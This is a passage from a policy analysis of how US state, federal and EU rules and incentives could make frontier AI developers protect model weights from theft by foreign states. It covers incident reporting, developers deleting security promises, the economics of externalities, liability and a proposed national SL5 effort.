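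A compliance audit checks whether the developer follows the law and its own framework, not whether someone can steal the weights. The auditor can check that promised hardware limits on outgoing data exist and work, but has little to check if the framework promises only reasonable precautions. SB 315 doesn't require simulated attacks, and it asks for experience with people who understand frontier model safety, which isn't the same as experience with foreign intelligence services.

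Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who should be allowed to assess AI developers. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that would certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register could help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors.

### When does a developer have to report a theft?

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a leading model and uses them to search intercepted emails. The developer discovers the theft, but nobody is hurt.

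A developer whose model weights were quietly stolen wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. All three count unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Their definitions also cover other cases, such as harm from a realised catastrophic risk, but a quiet theft doesn't fit those either.

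Even if the thief later used the model to hurt someone, the developer might never learn that its model was involved, since an intelligence service would be unlikely to disclose it. The condition that triggers the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines therefore matters more than their length, because most state thefts would never meet it.

Lawmakers had some reason to keep the definition narrow, since a duty to report every unauthorised access could overwhelm officials with minor cases, such as an employee opening the wrong folder. But they could have avoided this by requiring reports only when someone copies a substantial part of the weights. New York's earlier version had a similar filter, covering only incidents that gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm.

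The EU's rules come closer to what a government would need. Article 55, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to report it after learning of it. An American company that had signed the Code might therefore have to tell EU officials about a theft that it would not have to report to California.

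### Federal policy

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer that ignored it would not face a fine.

The federal government can demand more of developers as a customer. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering cybersecurity and physical security. The department could enforce such requirements through its contracts, as it already does for contractors that hold sensitive information. However, they would bind only developers that want the department's business. The earlier audits of contractors also show that contract requirements achieve little if nobody checks compliance.

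SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A federal law that replaced the state laws with a weaker standard could therefore remove the duty to follow a published framework.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI argued that a federal law would need to require reasonable cybersecurity protections, not just a published policy, and let agencies set and enforce standards. ARI called New York's bill a better model because it required reasonable protections and safeguards. The bill was later amended, and New York's law is now much closer to SB 53.

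The argument for the lighter approach is that security requirements go out of date quickly. If a legislature had written RAND's seven-day limit for critical updates into law in 2024, the rule would still be based on the attackers of 2024. To avoid this problem, ARI proposed letting an agency update the standards. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations about which models and developers the law should cover, but not about how well those developers should protect their weights.

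### Can a company delete its promise?

Suppose a large developer states in its published framework that it will protect the weights of its best model against foreign intelligence services. A year later, it finds that the necessary hardware would delay its next model, and on 1 June it deletes that commitment from the framework.

California law allows the developer to drop this promise. If the change is material, as it surely is here, the developer has until 1 July to publish the new framework and a justification. The law doesn't give anyone the power to reject the justification, so "our competitors don't offer this protection" would probably be enough. People could also keep relying on the promise for up to a month after the developer had dropped it.

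Deleting the promise is different from breaking it. If the developer's security was too weak in April, when the promise was still in the framework, the attorney general could seek a fine for that period despite the later deletion. A company that expects to fall short of a promise therefore has a good reason to delete it before that happens.

| Rules | What happens when the developer deletes the promise? |
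|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Allowed only if the remaining protection is still adequate |
| **EU Code of Practice** | The developer must explain the change to the Commission; dropping states is a breach if the developer expects them to attack |
| **California** | Allowed, with a published justification within 30 days |
| **New York**, from January 2027 | Allowed, with a published justification within 30 days |
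| **Illinois**, from January 2028 | Allowed, with a published justification within 30 days; an auditor checks compliance each year |
| **White House Accord** | Free of legal consequences, because the accord is voluntary |
| **Defence contract** | Depends on whether the contract requires the protection |

Of these jurisdictions, only the EU could forbid the deletion itself. Signatories of the Code have to keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their framework, and give the Commission the new version within five business days. If the Commission thinks a model needs protection against states, it can object that the new security goal leaves out an expected attacker. But the Code doesn't always require companies to publish their full framework, so the public might learn less about the change under the European rules than under California's.

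When Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, it explained this only in the policy's changelog. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish both the modified framework and the justification "clearly and conspicuously". Anthropic could still have withdrawn the promise under this law, but an explanation in a changelog that few people read might not have been enough. No court has had to decide this question.

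Anthropic's May 2025 change to its insider rule would be a harder case, because the duty applies only to a "material modification" and the company considered the change minor. The developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. To challenge that judgement, the attorney general would first have to notice the change, which in this case was a reworded footnote.

A developer can drop a promise even more easily if it made it only in a blog post or an interview, because the duty to justify changes applies only to the framework. Under all three state laws, a developer that never promised to stop state attackers could leave them out of its first framework, and would then have no change to justify.

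## What would make developers keep a costly security standard?

A developer has a reason to delete a security promise whenever keeping it costs more than the company expects to lose from a theft. That expected loss includes the company's own lost sales and damaged reputation, but not harm to others. If criminals use a stolen model to shut down hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm, which economists call an externality. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to look for it.

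### Why a company stops too early

Suppose strict security costs a developer $300 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $20 billion. (All these figures are invented, as are those in the next two tables.) The expected gain per year is the cut in risk multiplied by the loss:

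- for the company, 0.10 × $2 billion = $200 million
- for society, 0.10 × $20 billion = $2 billion

Society would gain $1.7 billion a year after paying for the security, but the company would lose $100 million and so has a financial reason not to buy it. The company would still buy cheaper protection if, for example, the first $50 million cut the risk by five points and saved it $100 million. Under this model, companies would have decent but incomplete security. That fits the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are near SL3, although technical difficulty could also explain those reports.

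The result also depends on how well the security works. If it cut the risk by only one percentage point, society would gain $200 million, so spending $300 million would not be worthwhile even for society as a whole. RAND's experts disagree about whether the SL4 and SL5 measures achieve much, and that disagreement affects the economic argument too.

A government can change the company's calculation in several ways.

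| Change | Company's yearly result from investing, compared with not investing |
|---|---|
| None | −$100 million |
| A certain fine of $150 million a year for companies without the protection | +$50 million |
| A subsidy of $150 million a year for companies with it | +$50 million |
| Liability for half of other people's losses, or $9 billion per theft | +$800 million |
| Secret intelligence that helps the same measures cut the risk by 16 points | +$20 million |

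The fine deters the company only if it thinks it is likely enough to be caught. If the authorities have a one-in-four chance of noticing the missing protection, a $150 million fine has an expected cost of only $37.5 million, and the company still saves money by leaving the protection out. The fine would have to exceed $400 million to change that decision. California's maximum is far lower, at $1 million per violation.

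Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose there are two similar developers, and strict security delays new models. If only one of them invests in security, it loses another $150 million a year in business to its rival.

| | Neither invests | Only one invests | Both invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No subsidy** | $0 each | −$250 million for the investor, +$150 million for the rival | −$100 million each |
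| **Subsidy of $150 million per investor** | $0 each | −$100 million for the investor, +$150 million for the rival | +$50 million each |

A rule that binds both companies prevents either from taking the other's customers. But without a subsidy, both would be $100 million worse off than if neither invested, so they would probably lobby against the rule. With the subsidy, both do better if both invest than if neither does, but each does better still if only the other invests. Both then have a reason to accept a binding rule, because it stops each from leaving the investment to the other.

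A shared rule also keeps a thief from simply turning to the less protected of two similar models.

### What other industries have tried

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States gets companies in other industries to protect dangerous or sensitive things. They found four elements that a compliance regime (the whole system of rules, checks and penalties) needs:

- **leadership and institutional capacity:** a body with the legal authority, staff and expertise to run the regime
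- **security requirements:** a clear statement of what companies must do or achieve
- **verification:** a way to find out whether they have done it
- **enforcement:** a cost for companies that haven't, such as a fine, the loss of a licence or bad publicity

When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied. But Mitch and colleagues had little public data on how secure the companies actually became, so they couldn't say which type of regime protects best.

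| | Nuclear power | Chemical facilities | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leadership** | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), until 2023 | Department of Health and Human Services |
| **Requirements** | Safeguards as a condition of the licence | 18 security outcomes for high-risk sites | Some fixed rules, plus measures that depend on the risk |
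| **Verification** | Inspections and required reports | Review of each site's security plan | At first mostly self-assessment, later some audits |
| **Enforcement** | Fines, or suspension or loss of the licence | Required corrections, until the legal authority expired | Fines, public list of breaches, prison in extreme cases |

Nuclear plant operators have the strongest incentive to comply, because they can't run their plants without a licence. A company that risks losing its whole business has far more reason to spend $300 million than one that risks a modest fine. The commission also uses operators' reports to decide where to inspect more closely.

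The chemical programme let companies choose how to reach the 18 outcomes. A university that kept dangerous chemicals in one building could control access to that building instead of fencing off the campus. Even so, a 2020 review found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for the sites in more than a decade.

In 2023, the programme's legal authority expired, and CISA could no longer enforce the standards. The chemicals were as dangerous as before, and more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such sites. An AI security law with an expiry date would have the same weakness. A developer that objected to building a shielded data centre could delay the work and hope that Congress failed to renew the law.

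In health care, the main problem was enforcement capacity. The rules cover more than a million organisations, and the department at first relied mostly on organisations to assess themselves. When it started auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Between 2010 and 2023, complaints and breaches rose sharply while the number of investigators fell by 30%, at one point to only 60.

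An AI regulator would have an easier job in this respect, because there are only a few frontier developers. It could inspect each of them thoroughly, as the nuclear commission does with power plants, but it would face the same shortage of qualified people as private auditors.

The electricity industry offers the closest parallel to AI developers' voluntary promises. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, American and Canadian utilities created a body to set voluntary reliability standards. Some companies didn't follow them fully, and the body itself asked for legal powers to enforce them. Congress granted those powers in 2005, building on the voluntary standards, but only after the largest blackout in the grid's history two years earlier.

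### Binding standards

The strictest plan that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI is a law with three tiers, based on how much computing is used to train a model. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to defend against states and let government hackers test their systems. Developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 would need a basic set of protections and a yearly audit. Developers of smaller models would register them, adopt basic protections and certify their own compliance.

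A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline for repairs, such as 30 days for a critical weakness. If it missed the deadline, it would be fined, for example at least $100,000 for a moderate violation such as incomplete documents, or at least $10 million plus perhaps $5 million a day for a critical one. At those rates, the fine for a critical violation would pass the $100 million shortfall in the invented example after 18 days. However, Mitch and colleagues also suggest a cap on a company's total fines, such as 2% of its annual revenue, which would be less than $100 million for any company with revenue below $5 billion.

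The regulator could also stop a company from training or releasing its most advanced models until it fixed serious weaknesses. This would probably deter developers more than the fines, since a few months' delay could cost a leading developer far more than $100 million.

Even this plan aims only for about SL3 and SL4. If a law demanded SL5 immediately, no developer could yet comply.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would be modeled on how the United States classifies nuclear sites and laboratories that handle germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers with full access to their buildings and models. Unlike the embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, they wouldn't need the company's invitation.

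### Contracts and liability

Another plan from Mitch and colleagues would make security a condition of federal contracts, with the required protection depending on what an agency uses the model for. A model handling personnel records would need at most SL3, one handling law enforcement data would need SL4, and one handling secret intelligence would need SL5. An agency could start this sooner than a new law could take effect, because the government already has purchasing rules.

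As with the Defense Department's contracts, a company can decline the business, and the money may be too little to persuade it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on adopting commercial AI. Even if one company had received all of it, that company would have needed to keep about half as profit to cover the $100 million shortfall in the example. The incentive grows with the government's spending, but it may never be large enough for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

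The contract also has to cover the developer's own copies of the model weights. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can offer models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying all the same controls to their own development systems. A thief could then steal the developer's copy instead of the government's.

Liability, by contrast, makes the developer pay for some of the harm to others. In the example, the company would invest if a theft cost it $3 billion instead of $2 billion. Courts would therefore need to add only $1 billion to its expected loss from a theft, much less than the $18 billion that falls on others. If victims could prove their case only one time in four, courts would have to award $4 billion each time they did. Victims would have very little evidence if an intelligence service used the stolen model in secret, and a small developer might go bankrupt before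 it had paid.

The liability in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is narrower. It covers high-risk military and intelligence uses and applies to companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warning signs or misrepresent how safe their systems are. This would encourage honesty, but a company that openly admitted it couldn't stop state hackers might not have to pay anything.

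*AI Security Priorities* suggests a safe harbour, which is legal protection for companies verified to follow the best security practices. This would give developers a reason to invite inspectors in. But if lawmakers set the required level too low, it could also protect weak security, since a company that had met that level would gain nothing in court by doing more.

### A national sprint to SL5

Nevo proposes that the government pay for much of the work that companies have little reason to do on their own. The White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year effort across defence, energy, intelligence and research agencies, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. The aim is to have SL5 protection ready if the country needs it.

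The most expensive part is a data centre that can withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. Nevo would build it in three steps:

1. Agencies study whether they can adapt existing buildings and what a new one would require.
2. The government funds small prototypes that can run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. They would also serve as emergency shelters for a model that turns out to be dangerous after training.
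3. Government and industry build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much like the Energy Department's laboratories.

The second step partly solves a problem with if-then commitments. A developer that unexpectedly crossed a threshold could move the weights into an existing building instead of starting to build one. But it would also have to destroy or protect its other copies of the weights, and a small prototype couldn't serve millions of customers.

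The sprint also includes quarterly test attacks by the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA on strategically important AI systems. Their teams would use zero-days, break into buildings and start with an insider's credentials. This would largely remove the gap in ability between hired test teams and real state attackers.

*AI Security Priorities* roughly estimates that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years on their own, with private money. SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. If these estimates are right, a sprint of two or three years could prepare the components of SL5 but probably couldn't achieve it, and the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is optimistic.

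These proposals don't come from independent groups. Nevo is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities* and gave strategic advice on Mitch and colleagues' study. Several of the paper's other authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers and governments. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations, and RAND had outside reviewers look for bias. These ties don't make the proposals wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were independent.

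The Energy Department's laboratories are also an imperfect model, because their security reforms stalled for years under government ownership. A new site would need one person in charge and a budget that survived a change of president. *AI Security Priorities* recommends multiyear funding and notes that similar partnerships often have contracts of more than 20 years.

### Sharing what spies know

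Governments can help developers at much lower cost by telling them which attacks to expect. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked better information sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. For example, a company warned that a foreign service is trying to bribe data centre technicians could spend its next million dollars on securing those technicians' access instead of on another firewall.

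Mitch and colleagues describe two ways to share such a warning. The government can give clearances to some of the company's employees, or remove the details that would expose its sources and send the rest to everyone who needs it. Cleared employees would see more detail, but they would have to read it in a secure room and couldn't share it with most colleagues.

More information doesn't always help. Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with too many agencies. Companies also barely used some of the government's earlier information-sharing schemes. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggest that developers first explain what they need, and that a single agency then act as their main contact.

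Developers could warn each other too, but a company may fear that a rival or a regulator will use what it admits against it. Legal protection for honest reports would help, as long as it lasts. In 2015 Congress passed a law protecting companies that share cyber threat information, but set it to expire after ten years. The chemical programme ended because its law also had an expiry date.

### Promises that bind once rivals match them

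Developers could also create a shared rule themselves. Each could promise to reach SL4 within 18 months of the day all the competitors on a named list have signed the same promise. No company would have to go first, because all the promises would take effect together. Anthropic currently promises to delay if all its close competitors are well protected. That promise is weaker because it takes effect only after the others have built their protection.

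The commitment would have to specify who counts as a competitor, who checks the security and what happens to a company that cheats. In the subsidised example, a company gains $50 million by keeping its promise and $150 million by breaking it while its rival keeps theirs. If each company had paid a deposit of more than $100 million, to be forfeited if it cheated, and the auditor was certain to detect cheating, neither would do better by cheating than by keeping its promise.

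Without the subsidy, neither company would want such a deal, because both would lose $100 million by keeping it. Matching promises solve the problem of losing customers to a careless rival, but harm would still fall on outsiders. One important competitor could also block the agreement by refusing to sign. And the companies would need legal advice before signing, since *AI Security Priorities* lists antitrust law (which restricts cooperation between competitors) as a possible barrier even to sharing information.

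Mitch and colleagues propose a looser version, in which an industry body certifies its members' security. Companies would join voluntarily but would have to accept audits and let the body publish their failures. Mitch and colleagues expect the body's standards to be fairly lenient, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining.

### Objections and replies

Developers already have an incentive to protect their models. In the example, it is worth $200 million a year, which is enough to justify a good deal of security but not the most expensive kind. Many people in industry and politics think the existing incentive is enough. As Arnold (2025) describes their argument in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, companies want to avoid both a catastrophe and Chinese domination, so the government should let them innovate while using export controls to slow China down. Arnold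 replies that commercial companies can't be expected to defend themselves against a determined state without help.

Strict rules may also favour large companies. A security bill of $300 million is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $30 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $300 million. Mitch and colleagues report that start-ups with fewer than 50 employees already find the security rules for defence work a serious barrier. Their tiers would spare the smallest AI developers, but the middle tier starts at a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it could burden many companies whose models no state would try to steal. A higher threshold would help, as would government-funded facilities that small developers could rent.

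Companies may also treat a standard as a checklist. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules can come to believe they are secure because they have completed every step. Rules that specify an outcome, such as stopping state hackers from copying the weights, leave more room for judgement. But inspectors may then disagree about what is good enough, and small companies struggle to write the plans such rules require. A sensible compromise is to require a few basic measures from everyone and then test the whole system with realistic attacks.

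Some of the proposals would give the state great control. Arnold wants the government to treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets, though he has also written about the harm that excessive secrecy does. Officials could then decide who may work on a model and what researchers may publish. A government that can halt a company's training could also use that power to punish the company over an unrelated dispute, and a government that owns the building where a model is kept could be tempted to use the model.

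There are ways to limit this. Mitch and colleagues propose that a five-member, Senate-confirmed board oversee major enforcement decisions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would restrict examiners to national security and keep them out of business decisions. That line is hard to draw, because halting a training run for security reasons is also a major business decision. A right to a quick court appeal would also help. At a government-owned site, the contract could let the developer keep the encryption keys, so that the government could guard the building but not run the model.

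Another objection is that a developer that acts alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic used this argument to justify dropping its promise to pause. In the example without a subsidy, the company that invests alone loses $250 million while its rival gains. This is a good argument against relying on one company's conscience, but not against a law or matching promise that also binds the rival. A developer that gives this reason for weak security should be willing to support such a law or promise.

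A national rule wouldn't bind foreign developers, however, and they could gain ground if strict security slowed research at home. Nevo replies that developing security tools in advance doesn't by itself slow AI down, because nobody has to use them until the danger justifies it. This is true of government research and spare buildings, but developers will slow down once they start using them.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose a country's developers are eight months ahead of a foreign rival, and a theft would erase the whole lead. Security that cuts the yearly risk of theft by 10 percentage points then saves an average of 0.8 months of lead a year. If it also slows research by 10%, the country loses 1.2 months a year, so it would keep more of its lead without the security. If the slowdown were only 5%, or 0.6 months, the security would be worthwhile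 even on this narrow measure. Counting the damage a thief could do with the model would strengthen the case for security. The case also depends heavily on whether restricted interfaces and weight enclaves limit the slowdown as intended.
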